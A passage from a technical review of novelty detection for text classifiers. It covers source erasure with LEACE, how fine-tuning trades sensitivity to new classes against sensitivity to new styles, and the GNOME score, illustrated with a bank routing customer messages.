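3. Apply the map to all the training embeddings and to every new one.
4. Recompute the class centres and the covariance from the erased embeddings, and invert the covariance with a pseudoinverse.
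5. Reset the threshold on held-out ID texts from all the sources.

Rounding errors can leave a small variance, such as 10⁻¹², in a deleted direction, and an ordinary inverse would magnify them enormously, so the pseudoinverse needs a cutoff. Linderman and colleagues discard directions with a variance below about 10⁻⁷. Keeping only 95% of the variance, as Bolluyt and Comaniciu sometimes do, would delete many more directions than the source requires. The distance threshold also needs resetting, because fewer directions now contribute to the distance and the old threshold would accept too many texts.

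LEACE changes the embeddings less than an ordinary projection along the difference of averages, but this does not improve a Mahalanobis detector. With the covariance of (0.8, 0.8), LEACE moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the projection. Both methods leave only topic minus style, multiplied by different constants, and Mahalanobis distance cancels the constants. For two sources, the two therefore give the same scores, provided the detector re-estimates the covariance without shrinkage. LEACE's smaller change is an advantage for nearest-neighbour and cosine distances, which do not correct for scale.

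### Clustering and search after erasure

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current text embeddings. It compares clustering and search in ten embedding models before and after applying LEACE.

For clustering, they combined US congressional bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy topics. They erased the source, sorted the texts into 21 clusters and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains a single topic. For search, they used pairs of texts about the same event, such as two summaries of one court case from different publishers or in different languages. These are the results for a small, mainly English model and a large multilingual one:

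| Sources | Measure | MiniLM, before → after | Multilingual E5-large, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Purity | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.224 → 0.373 |
| Orders and newspapers | Purity | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.273 → 0.283 |
| LexisNexis and Wikipedia, US cases | Recall@1 | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.209 → 0.381 |
| LexisNexis and Oyez, US cases | Recall@1 | 0.651 → 0.693 | 0.636 → 0.791 |
| German and Italian, Swiss cases | Recall@1 | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.175 → 0.826 |
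| French and Italian, Swiss cases | Recall@1 | 0.040 → 0.260 | 0.831 → 0.983 |

All ten models improved in all these comparisons. The most striking result is the rise in Recall@1 from 0.18 to 0.83 for German and Italian. Before erasure, texts in the same language were often closer together than two summaries of the same case in different languages. MiniLM remained poor on that pair, presumably because it encodes little of the meaning of German or Italian text, and erasure can only uncover similarity that an encoder already represents.

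The gains were largest where the source dominated the embedding. Across the search tests, the improvement in Recall@1 correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance along the embeddings' most variable direction. Deleting the most variable directions, without using source labels, helped less consistently and badly damaged performance on unrelated benchmarks.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether LEACE causes such damage. They took maps fitted to the policy texts and the US court summaries and applied them to legal and news search tasks and to sentence similarity tests. Performance was about the same as without erasure, though one legal search task improved slightly, from 0.197 to 0.218. It is plausible that performance changed so little, since each map deletes only one direction out of hundreds, but they checked only two of the ten models.

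These tests measure search rather than novelty detection. A search succeeds if the correct document is closer than the others, whereas a detector must flag a text when even the closest known text is too far away. The search results suggest that differences in meaning remain after erasure, since the correct case must still rank above hundreds of others. But every event in the paired data has a match, so the tests contain nothing that a detector should flag as new. Fan and colleagues also fitted each map to the same pool of texts they searched, while a detector has to apply its map to messages that arrive later.

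Erasure did not always help, even for search. It did not improve results on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which LEACE gave mixed results on multilingual search, possibly because the task was to match short queries with documents rather than documents with one another.

### Tests on novelty detection

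Nobody appears to have published a direct test of source erasure, domain-adversarial training or an independence penalty in a text novelty detector. The last two remove source information during training. Domain-adversarial training trains a second classifier to predict the source from the embedding, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail. An independence penalty adds a term to the training loss that estimates how much the embedding reveals about the source.

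The closest work on text concerns classification. In *What's in a Domain?*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) used adversarial training to improve sentiment analysis and language identification on new domains. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) removed information about the top-level phrase structure of sentences from RoBERTa embeddings. This raised accuracy in detecting machine-written text in new domains by 3% on average, and by 6% when the classifier moved from Wikipedia to Reddit. That classifier had labelled examples of both human and machine writing, so it did not have to detect an unknown class.

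The direct evidence comes from images. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that detection gets worse as backgrounds correlate more strongly with the training labels, and that new objects on familiar backgrounds are the hardest to detect. In one test, the known classes are waterbirds, usually photographed over water, and landbirds, usually photographed over land. A boat on water is a new object on a familiar background, much like an unknown request in a customer's usual tone.

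Zhang and Ranganath combined the weights given above with a penalty that makes the embedding and the class label jointly independent of the background. Their method follows *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which used a similar approach to make classifiers more robust. Adding the penalty and weights generally improved Mahalanobis detection of new objects on familiar backgrounds. The exceptions were coloured digits and one of the two tests on photographs of faces, where the results varied widely. When both object and background were new, detection mostly stayed the same or improved.

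Zhang and Ranganath also explain why a simpler penalty can fail. If nearly all waterbirds appear over water, an embedding that contains no information about the background can contain almost none about the bird. LEACE distorted topic in the two-dimensional example for the same reason, because topic and source were correlated. Domain-adversarial training, which imposes this simpler constraint, gave an AUROC of 81.1% on the bird images, compared with 81.0% for ordinary training in the same set of experiments. Zhang and Ranganath's weights alone raised AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%. These figures use a score from the classifier's outputs, so they show the value of balancing the data rather than of erasing a direction.

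A bank also wants to accept known requests in new styles. In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) tested the equivalent problem with images. They left some combinations out of training, such as one car model facing left and another facing right, and counted a false alarm if the detector later flagged them. Their encoder learns by contrasting each image only with others that share its value of the unwanted attribute, and the novelty score is then a nearest-neighbour distance. They report fewer such false alarms and better detection overall.

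This training resembles the use of single-source batches, which Fan and colleagues suspect leaves text sources separated. But Cohen and colleagues aim to spread the images for each attribute value over the whole embedding space, so that the groups overlap. They acknowledge that this overlap does not guarantee similar embeddings for an image of a car facing left and one of the same car facing right.

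*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the deletion of directions. Its classifier recognised malignant skin lesions, and the OOD images had ink marks on the skin. Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles a lesion, much better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher. The colour differences lay mostly along directions in which ordinary images also varied a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Projecting out these directions narrowed the gap between colours for several distance-based detectors. But Anthony and colleagues used the OOD images to find the directions, and they wanted the detector to flag ink of every colour, whereas a bank would delete directions to make its detector ignore a difference.

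If the bank has no source labels, it can keep the style directions and give each class several centres. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) first assigns each training image to the nearest class centre. Images assigned to the wrong class probably share a background with that class, so the method puts them in separate groups within their own class. It then reassigns each image to the nearest group in its class, recomputes the centres and scores new images by their distance to the closest centre. On image sets with misleading backgrounds, AUROC was 4.7% higher and FPR95 9.3% lower, on average, than with the next-best method. A bank might get separate centres for typed and spoken reports of lost cards this way, but only if its training data contain both.

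### Where erasure does nothing or removes too much

If a bank's training messages all come from one web chat, it has no second source to compare them with when fitting the map. It could create one by rewriting the messages in other styles, then average the difference between each message's embedding and that of its rewrite, much as Jang and colleagues did with translations. The map would then remove the style of the rewrites, which may differ from the style of real customers.

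The map also does little to remove styles absent from the fitting data. A map fitted to chat and phone deletes one direction from RoBERTa-base's 768-dimensional embedding, and one fitted to three channels deletes at most two. If the bank later starts scanning handwritten letters, the map will help only to the extent that letters differ from the bank's existing messages along the deleted directions.

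Linear erasure equalises the averages of the sources but not their spread, and Mahalanobis distance depends on spread. Suppose chat and phone messages have the same average along some direction, with a variance of 1 for chat and 4 for phone. The direction has no covariance with the source label, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. If the two sources are equally common, the pooled variance is 2.5. The direction then adds an average of 0.4 to the squared distance of chat messages and 1.6 to that of phone messages, so phone messages will still produce more false alarms.

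Stronger erasure can remove such traces, but it also removes more useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, start with a linear erasure and then learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of embeddings similar across groups. On biographies like those in the LEACE experiment, this reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. The projection kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A novelty detector might lose even more, since the differences that reveal an unknown request may not be the ones that help with a known task.

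*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) argues that an embedding for anomaly detection should keep as much information about the input as possible but be independent of its source. These aims conflict when the difference between sources is also what makes an input new. If the bank's two sources are private and business customers, the direction between them partly encodes who is asking. Deleting it helps the detector accept a company's report of a lost card, but also removes some of the information that makes "please add my employee to my card" a new request. Similarly, if phone transcripts contain speech-recognition errors that typed messages lack, the direction between them partly encodes those errors, so deleting it will make a transcript too garbled to understand look more familiar.

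## Measuring what is lost on unfamiliar domains and styles

Erasing a style direction deliberately makes a detector less sensitive to style, but fine-tuning on class labels can also do this as a side effect. In 2023, Chen and colleagues measured the size of that side effect by comparing the main types of detector on eight pairs of datasets, four for semantic shift and four for background shift.

For semantic shift, Chen and colleagues took the ID and OOD texts from the same collection. They held out some classes from two news collections (AGNews and News Category) and used two sets of requests to assistants (ROSTD and CLINC150) that already included unknown requests. For background shift, they paired the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, and paired tweets with Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw), both labelled for toxicity. Each of these four datasets served once as ID and once as OOD.

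They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for up to five epochs and averaged all results over five random seeds. These are the average FPR95 figures:

| Encoder and score | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, Mahalanobis | 70.68% | 29.90% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 33.89% | 80.95% |
| + supervised contrastive loss, Mahalanobis | 38.15% | 82.57% |
| + margin loss, Mahalanobis | 37.57% | 51.68% |
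| Untuned, nearest neighbour | 63.92% | 28.67% |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | 32.84% | 80.99% |
| Cross-entropy, local outlier factor | 42.78% | 74.86% |
| Cross-entropy, highest probability | 56.89% | 88.94% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 93.42% | 65.81% |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy halved the error on unseen classes but raised the error on background shift by 51 points. Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same result, so the trade-off doesn't depend on Mahalanobis distance. The classifier's maximum probability had the highest error on background shift, at 89%, compared with 95% for random guessing.

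Perplexity detected background shift well in the 2021 comparison by Arora and colleagues but failed on the toxicity data. With tweets as the in-distribution data, its AUROC was 34.6%, which means that the Wikipedia comments usually had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the tweets it had been trained on.

### Results for each pair

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table gives the Mahalanobis FPR95 for each pair, with the average length of the texts in tokens:

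| ID and OOD data | Length, ID / OOD | Untuned | Cross-entropy | + supervised contrastive | + margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB | 19 / 230 | 0.01% | 91.28% | 88.05% | 32.61% |
| IMDB and SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 1.54% | 47.78% | 63.11% | 4.70% |
| Tweets and Jigsaw | 17 / 68 | 44.40% | 88.49% | 84.53% | 72.51% |
| Jigsaw and tweets | 68 / 17 | 73.65% | 96.25% | 94.57% | 96.90% |
| News Category, unseen classes | 30 / 29 | 90.14% | 58.16% | 67.00% | 59.31% |
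| AGNews, unseen classes | 23 / 21 | 87.64% | 64.06% | 69.26% | 67.48% |
| ROSTD, unknown requests | 7 / 7 | 31.33% | 1.06% | 3.42% | 11.07% |
| CLINC150, unknown requests | 8 / 9 | 73.30% | 12.26% | 12.90% | 12.40% |

Neither contrastive loss beat plain cross-entropy on any of the four semantic pairs. Some of the differences are too small to matter, such as 0.14 points for the margin loss on CLINC150, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between seeds. But these results show no sign that tighter classes help detect new ones, and that idea was the original reason for adding a contrastive loss.

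The margin loss helped with background shift, though about 87% of its improvement came from the film reviews. With tweets as ID data, it lowered FPR95 by 16 points, to 72.51%, which is still poor. With Jigsaw as ID data, it made no useful difference. Practitioners can't assume that the margin loss will recover sensitivity to new domains outside film reviews.

The supervised contrastive loss raised average AUROC on background shift from 72.3% to 76.7%, but made FPR95 slightly worse. It evidently gave many shifted texts higher novelty scores without moving enough of them past the strict threshold that FPR95 uses.

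### Feature loss as the explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to fine-tuning, which they say discards some of the general features of text that RoBERTa learned in pretraining. These features can reveal a change of source, but the model doesn't need them to predict the labels.

As fine-tuning on SST-2 made the classifier more accurate, the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. Probes for sentence length and swapped words also became less accurate.

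This is weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. A more direct test, which the paper does not include, would be to erase length from the untuned embeddings and see whether IMDB reviews become harder to detect.

Results from other layers support the explanation. In their 2022 paper, averaging all the layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa restored both the length probe's accuracy and the detection of IMDB reviews. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that intermediate layers of image classifiers detected covariate shift (the usual name for background shift in image research) better than the output did. It suggests that the earliest layers, which respond to edges and other simple patterns, are good candidates, but no single layer was best in all cases. Fine-tuning may therefore remove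 information about form mainly from the last layer, which is the one most detectors use.

The number of classes may also affect how much is lost. All four ID datasets for background shift have two classes, while those for semantic shift have 4, 5, 12 and 150. A two-class classifier needs only one direction of the embedding, so its training depends less on preserving other differences between texts. The 51-point loss may therefore overstate the loss for a bank with dozens of request types. Nobody appears to have measured background shift on the same texts while varying the number of labels.

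### The length confound

IMDB reviews are on average twelve times as long as SST-2 extracts, so word count alone could separate most of them. The untuned encoder's nearly perfect scores on these two pairs may show little more than sensitivity to length. It did much worse on the toxicity pairs, where one source is only four times as long as the other.

The paper's tests on unrelated tasks show a similar pattern. When the ID data was 20 Newsgroups, whose posts average 289 tokens, the untuned encoder wrongly accepted as ID 0.01% of the OOD texts, which came from six datasets averaging 10 to 48 tokens. When the ID data was SST-2, which was similar in length to most of the OOD datasets, the rate was 35.79%. Margin training lowered the rate to 29.43% on SST-2 but raised it to 18.51% on 20 Newsgroups.

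Length can't explain all of the results. The untuned encoder detected two-thirds of ROSTD's unknown requests, although known and unknown requests both average seven tokens. Even without the film reviews, fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 on background shift from 59% to 92%. The loss on the toxicity data is smaller than the headline figure but still large, though those texts also differ in length.

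Separating length from other aspects of form requires texts of equal length from different sources. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* provides a design for this. Arora and colleagues appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 extracts, using Wikipedia articles for the ID versions and online comments for the OOD versions. Perplexity detected the difference better as the appended text got longer, while the classifier's confidence responded less. Arora and colleagues did not test embedding distances, and Chen and colleagues did not match their datasets for length, so it is unclear how much of the reported loss is lost sensitivity to length alone.

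If a bank's detector has stopped reacting to length, it will accept a two-page letter about a lost card, which is probably what the bank wants. But if it has also stopped reacting to vocabulary and sentence structure, it may accept text from a source on which the classifier has never worked.

### Trying to preserve the pretrained features

If fine-tuning harms detection by discarding features, changing the encoder less should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

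- **RecAdam**, a training algorithm designed to limit how much a model forgets from pretraining.
- **A faster output layer**, with a learning rate ten times that of the encoder, so that the output layer does more of the adapting.
- **Linear probing before fine-tuning**, which first trains the output layer with the encoder frozen and then trains both together.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the output layer starts with random class vectors. Cross-entropy moves each embedding along differences between those vectors, so the first updates move the embeddings in largely arbitrary directions. Training the output layer first gives it useful class vectors and makes the classifier more accurate, so the later updates to the encoder are smaller and move the embeddings in better directions.

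The Mahalanobis FPR95 figures, averaged over the same eight pairs, were:

| Training | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70.68% | 29.90% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.89% | 80.95% |
| RecAdam | 33.13% | 78.39% |
| Faster output layer | 31.63% | 76.18% |
| Linear probing first | 41.59% | 60.26% |

Linear probing before fine-tuning recovered about 41% of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost on background shift, but lost about 21% of what ordinary fine-tuning had gained on semantic shift. The margin loss did better on average, recovering 57% and losing 10%. The faster output layer slightly improved detection of both kinds of shift, so improving one does not always make the other worse.

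All three results fit the feature-loss explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not report probe results for these encoders, so we can't tell whether linear probing preserved information about length and word order or helped in some other way. None of the methods came close to the untuned encoder on background shift.

### Other encoders and more recent studies

Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. The trade-off appeared in both, though RoBERTa-base had by far the largest loss:

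| Encoder | Semantic shift, untuned → tuned | Background shift, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.01% → 33.08% | 60.61% → 85.05% |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.68% → 33.89% | 29.90% → 80.95% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.60% → 34.62% | 58.72% → 83.33% |

The three encoders differed by 31 points on background shift before fine-tuning, but were within about four points of one another afterwards. The headline loss of 51 points, for RoBERTa-base, therefore partly reflects that encoder's unusual sensitivity before fine-tuning. The other two encoders lost about 24 points each.

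Arora and colleagues reported in 2021 that confidence scores from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large detected a shift from IMDB to Yelp much better than those from RoBERTa-base. They speculated that the larger model had kept some background features. Mahalanobis distance showed no such advantage in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Results from larger generative models suggest that the loss may be avoidable, at least for far-domain inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests with SST-2 as ID data, LLaMA-7B still accepted less than 1% of texts from other tasks after fine-tuning, while RoBERTa-large's rate rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. They did not test LLaMA on known classes in a new form. Rounding the untuned model's weights to 8 bits to save memory lowered AUROC from 99.1% to 95.5%.

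Nobody appears to have repeated the eight-pair comparison with a text encoder from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from code. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and four encoders built for code on classification tasks. They then tested programs from the same classes that differed from the training programs in syntax, names, author or period. The Mahalanobis AUROC, averaged over tasks and encoders, was 66.3% for changes in names and other tokens, 58.5% for syntax, 55.5% for period and 51.5% for author. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID programs, the detector also accepted about 85% of those with changed tokens, close to the results for fine-tuned text encoders on background shift.

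Shi and colleagues stress that changes in syntax lowered accuracy by up to 15.7 points while every detector's AUROC stayed below 59%. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the 15.7-point drop comes from one dataset, while the AUROC is an average that includes datasets where accuracy barely changed or rose. Fine-tuned detectors did respond weakly to these changes, but the study reports no detection results for untuned encoders, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning caused this.

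One of their measurements does not fit a simple account of feature loss. For a task that matches descriptions to Python programs, they compared each program's embedding with that of a version that had different tokens but did the same thing. In CodeBERT's last layer, the average cosine similarity fell from about 0.975 before fine-tuning to 0.917 after. This is probably because names in a program often match words in its description, so they help with the task. Fine-tuning may therefore preserve or even strengthen a feature of form when it is useful for the task.

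### When ignoring style is the aim

A detector meant only for new meaning should accept a known request in a new style as often as it accepts any other known request. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, the ideal FPR95 on pure background shift is therefore 95%. By this standard, the cross-entropy detector's 80.95% is much better than the untuned detector's 29.90%, and the margin loss does harm by lowering it to 51.68%. If the detector is meant to flag new styles too, a lower FPR95 is better and the ranking reverses.

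Many researchers who work on images take this position. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tests this by counting familiar objects in a new style as ID, and finds that leading detectors perform much worse when they have to accept such images. It also reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics detects changes of style almost perfectly, so detecting them may not require a fine-tuned encoder. For a bank, the equivalent could be as simple as tracking message length and the share of misspelled words.

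Training a classifier to have low confidence on everything unfamiliar can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to have low confidence on a set of outlier images. It got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions fell.

Whether a missed change of style is costly depends mainly on how the classifier performs on the new texts. Suppose a wrong answer costs *m*, sending a message to a person costs *a*, and the classifier's error rate is *e*. Answering then costs *em* per message on average, so rejecting a whole source is worthwhile when

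m/a > 1/e

But if *m/a* also exceeds 1/e for the familiar source, the bank shouldn't be using the classifier at all. Flagging the new source is therefore useful only when *m/a* lies between the two values. The accuracies that Arora and colleagues reported in 2021 imply these ranges:

| Training data → new data | Accuracy | Values of m/a for which flagging helps |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.8% → 94.4% | None |
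| SST-2 → IMDB | 93.8% → 92.0% | 12.5 to 16 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.2% → 88.9% | 9 to 56 |
| SNLI → RTE | 90.1% → 67.5% | 3 to 10 |

The calculation assumes that nothing else indicates which answers are wrong, but it shows that the largest loss in Chen and colleagues' comparison, on SST-2 and IMDB, is among the least harmful. With a classifier trained on SST-2, rejecting 1,000 IMDB reviews would discard about 920 correct answers to avoid about 80 errors. For 1,000 RTE pairs, the figures would be 675 and 325, so rejection is worthwhile in many more applications. Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy on their own shifted datasets, so it is unknown how harmful the misses on toxic comments are.

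The loss in performance is much clearer in the code-matching task. When the tokens in Python programs changed, Recall@1 fell by 24 to 30 points, depending on the encoder. Nearest-neighbour distance detected such changes with an average AUROC of only 58.4%, so it would have given little warning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that starts operating at night, when the objects are familiar but performance may well fall.

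*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes Averly and Chao's proposal to judge each input, as *TrustLoRA* does, by whether the model classifies it correctly. This gives a clear way to score a detector once the new texts are labeled.

Flagging style can also affect some groups of customers more than others. Arora and colleagues cite a finding that, when comments were grouped by the demographic identities they mentioned, a toxicity classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 34.2% lower than average. They suggest that detecting such groups could help a system handle those comments differently, but warn that the same technique could be used to discriminate. At a bank, a detector that reacts to dialect would send some customers' messages to a slower queue even when the classifier could label them correctly.

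None of these arguments excuses accepting a text that belongs to no known class. Fine-tuning made this error more common too, as it had in Uppaal and colleagues' tests: with 20 Newsgroups as in-distribution data, it raised the acceptance rate for texts from other tasks from 0.01% to 15.75%.

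## Combining detectors and testing the result

Fine-tuning makes a detector more sensitive to new classes but less sensitive to new sources. A bank can keep the untuned encoder and run every message through both. In 2023 Chen and colleagues proposed GNOME, which combines the distances from the two encoders into one score.

### The GNOME score

The detector first computes the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance *D* of a message twice, once in the untuned encoder and once in the tuned one. The two distances have different scales, so it standardises each with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that distance over ID validation texts. It then averages the results:

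GNOME = ½ [ (D_untuned − μ_untuned)/σ_untuned + (D_tuned − μ_tuned)/σ_tuned ]

The validation texts need to be separate from the training texts, because training texts lie unusually close to the class centres fitted to them and would make μ and σ too small.

Suppose both distances average 800 on the bank's validation messages, with a standard deviation of 50 in the untuned encoder and 200 in the tuned one. Three invented messages then score as follows:

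| Message | Untuned distance | Tuned distance | Standardised | GNOME | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, I have lost my card. Please block it." | 780 | 760 | −0.4 and −0.2 | −0.3 | 770 |
| "Hello, I would like to add my daughter to my card, please." | 850 | 1,600 | 1.0 and 4.0 | 2.5 | 1,225 |
| "card gone, prob in the cab, kill it asap" | 1,050 | 860 | 5.0 and 0.3 | 2.65 | 955 |

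If the two distances are roughly normal on known messages and have a correlation of 0.5, 95% of known messages have a GNOME score below 1.42. With that threshold, GNOME flags both the new request and the slang. The corresponding threshold for the plain average is about 988, which does not flag the slang because the tuned distance varies more and dominates the average.

Averaging can also catch a message that neither distance would catch alone. Each standardised distance has a threshold of 1.64, so neither would flag a message at 1.5 on both, but its average of 1.5 exceeds the average's threshold of 1.42. However, averaging can miss a message that one distance would catch if that distance is only moderately high. A new request at 2.5 in the tuned encoder and −0.5 in the untuned one averages 1.0, so it isn't flagged.

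### Results on RoBERTa

These are the FPR95 figures for RoBERTa-base on the same eight pairs as before. The last column is the average for two ID datasets, SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, with OOD texts from other tasks.

| Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70.68% | 29.90% | 17.90% |
| Tuned | 33.89% | 80.95% | 32.29% |
| Tuned with margin loss | 37.57% | 51.68% | 23.97% |
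| GNOME | 36.10% | 36.88% | 13.02% |
| GNOME without standardising | 33.32% | 44.00% | 20.52% |

GNOME was about two points worse than the tuned encoder on semantic shift, but it recovered 86% of what fine-tuning had lost on background shift. On texts from other tasks it beat both of its components. Its advantage there over the untuned encoder came entirely from SST-2, where GNOME's FPR95 was 26.02% and the untuned encoder's was 35.79%. On 20 Newsgroups, GNOME and the untuned encoder both scored 0.01%. Taking the larger of the two standardised distances instead of their average was one to two points worse on every kind of shift.

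The encoder's pooling method also matters. When Chen and colleagues averaged the untuned encoder's last-layer token embeddings instead of using the first token's, GNOME's FPR95 on semantic shift fell to 33.43%, slightly below the tuned encoder's. Its FPR95 on background shift rose only to 38.33%.

Merging the embeddings worked much worse than merging the scores. Chen and colleagues tried averaging the two embeddings and joining them end to end, and report that FPR95 rose by about 20 points on semantic shift, with a slight gain, presumably on background shift. The result for the joined version is surprising because, if the two embeddings were uncorrelated within each class, the Mahalanobis distance to a class would be the sum of the two separate distances. That is much like GNOME without standardising, which did well on semantic shift. The poor result may come from correlations between the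 embeddings or from the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix with twice as many dimensions.

GNOME needs two encoder passes per message, so Chen and colleagues also compared it with ensembles, which add up the scores of several fine-tuned models trained from different random seeds. On background shift, an ensemble of two tuned models had an FPR95 of 81.35%, no better than one model, because both had lost the same information. On semantic shift, its FPR95 was 30.82%, five points lower than GNOME's with the same number of passes. An ensemble of five models reached 30.11%. A bank that wants to flag only new requests would do better to add a second tuned model than the untuned encoder, though it would have to train that second model.

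Nobody appears to have tested GNOME on an embedding model from 2025 or 2026.

### Other ways to merge scores

Standardising corrects the mean and spread of a score but not its shape, and two distances with differently shaped tails can still contribute unequally. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, convert each score to a p-value instead. For a novelty score, this is the share of ID validation inputs that score at least as high. They then combine the p-values with Fisher's method:

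combined score = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Fisher's method combines p-values through their product, so a message at 0.0025 on one score and 1 on the other ranks equally with a message at 0.05 on both. In tests on images with 14 different scores, it reached an average AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 89.3% for the mean of the standardised scores and 88.4% for the best single score. The half-point gain over the mean is small, and p-values need more data than standardising does. With 200 validation messages, every new message beyond the furthest of them gets the same p-value.

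Text detectors can also combine distances from different layers of one encoder. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computed Mahalanobis distances at every layer of fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging these distances gave an AUROC of only 74%, compared with 92% for the last layer alone, perhaps because the distances had different scales. An isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits separate its set of distances from those of ID texts, reached 94%. Averaging the embeddings over layers gave 80%, so the best method of combining scores again outperformed combining features. The ID and OOD texts came from different datasets, so it is unclear whether combining layers helps detect unseen classes from the same source.

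Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024), in *VI-OOD*, try to avoid the need for a second encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises p(y | x), the probability of the label given the text. They train on the joint probability instead:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

The additional factor rewards the model for representing the text itself, including features that do not predict the label.

### Two scores, two actions

In the invented example, the request to add a daughter and the slangy report of a lost card get nearly equal GNOME scores, 2.5 and 2.65. The bank can't help with the first, but its classifier may well answer the second correctly. The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that a detector should respond only to semantic shift, but notes that this is hard without examples of outliers.

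Keeping the two distances separate lets the bank respond differently:

| | Tuned distance ordinary | Tuned distance high |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned distance ordinary** | Send the classifier's answer | Ask a clarifying question and log a possible new request |
| **Untuned distance high** | Send the answer, and label a sample of such messages to check accuracy | Pass to a person |

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features* (Ding and Pang, 2024) also computes two scores, one from the main object in an image and one from the background, but then adds them together.

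Neither distance separates the two kinds of shift perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that, on average, the tuned distance flagged 66% of texts from new classes and 19% of known-class texts from a new source. The untuned distance flagged 29% of the new-class texts and 70% of the new-source texts. So some customers who only type differently will get an unnecessary clarifying question, and some new requests will go straight to the classifier.

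Two tests also produce more false alarms than one. If each accepts 95% of known messages, together they can flag up to 10% of them. Setting each to accept 97.5% keeps the total at 5% or less, but each test then misses more novel messages.

Even two categories of shift may be too few. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that shifts of the same type differ in their risks and in the responses that suit them. For a bank, speech-recognition errors and teenage slang are both background shift, but only the errors call for better transcription.

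### How the choice depends on the mix of novel inputs

A bank that wants one score to catch both kinds of shift should consider how often each occurs. Let *s* be the share of novel inputs that belong to new classes, and let the rest be known classes in a new form. The average FPR95 figures then give the percentage of novel inputs that each detector misses:

untuned: 70.68s + 29.90(1 − s) = 29.90 + 40.78s

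tuned: 33.89s + 80.95(1 − s) = 80.95 − 47.06s

GNOME: 36.10s + 36.88(1 − s) = 36.88 − 0.78s

The tuned detector misses fewer novel inputs than the untuned one when 80.95 − 47.06s < 29.90 + 40.78s, or s > 51.05/87.84 = 58%. GNOME misses fewer than the untuned detector when s > 6.98/41.56 = 17%, and fewer than the tuned one when s < 44.07/46.28 = 95%. If 1,000 novel inputs were split equally between the two kinds, the untuned detector would miss about 503, the tuned one 574 and GNOME 365.

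These are averages over a few datasets, so the calculation is only an illustration. The limits move when we change the encoder or leave out the film reviews, which differ greatly in length:

| Source of the FPR95 figures | Tuned beats untuned when *s* is above | GNOME is best when *s* is between |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, all eight pairs | 58% | 17% and 95% |
| RoBERTa-base, without the film reviews | 48% | 23% and 91% |
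| BERT-base | 37% | 11% and 85% |
| RoBERTa-large | 33% | 0% and 96% |

GNOME has the lowest error over most of the range in every row, but the point at which fine-tuning becomes worthwhile varies by 25 points between rows. If GNOME uses the average of the untuned RoBERTa-base's last-layer tokens, the upper limit disappears because its score then slightly beats the tuned detector on both kinds of shift.

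The calculation also treats all misses as equally costly. If missing a new request costs *c* times as much as missing a new style, we replace *s* with

cs / (cs + 1 − s)

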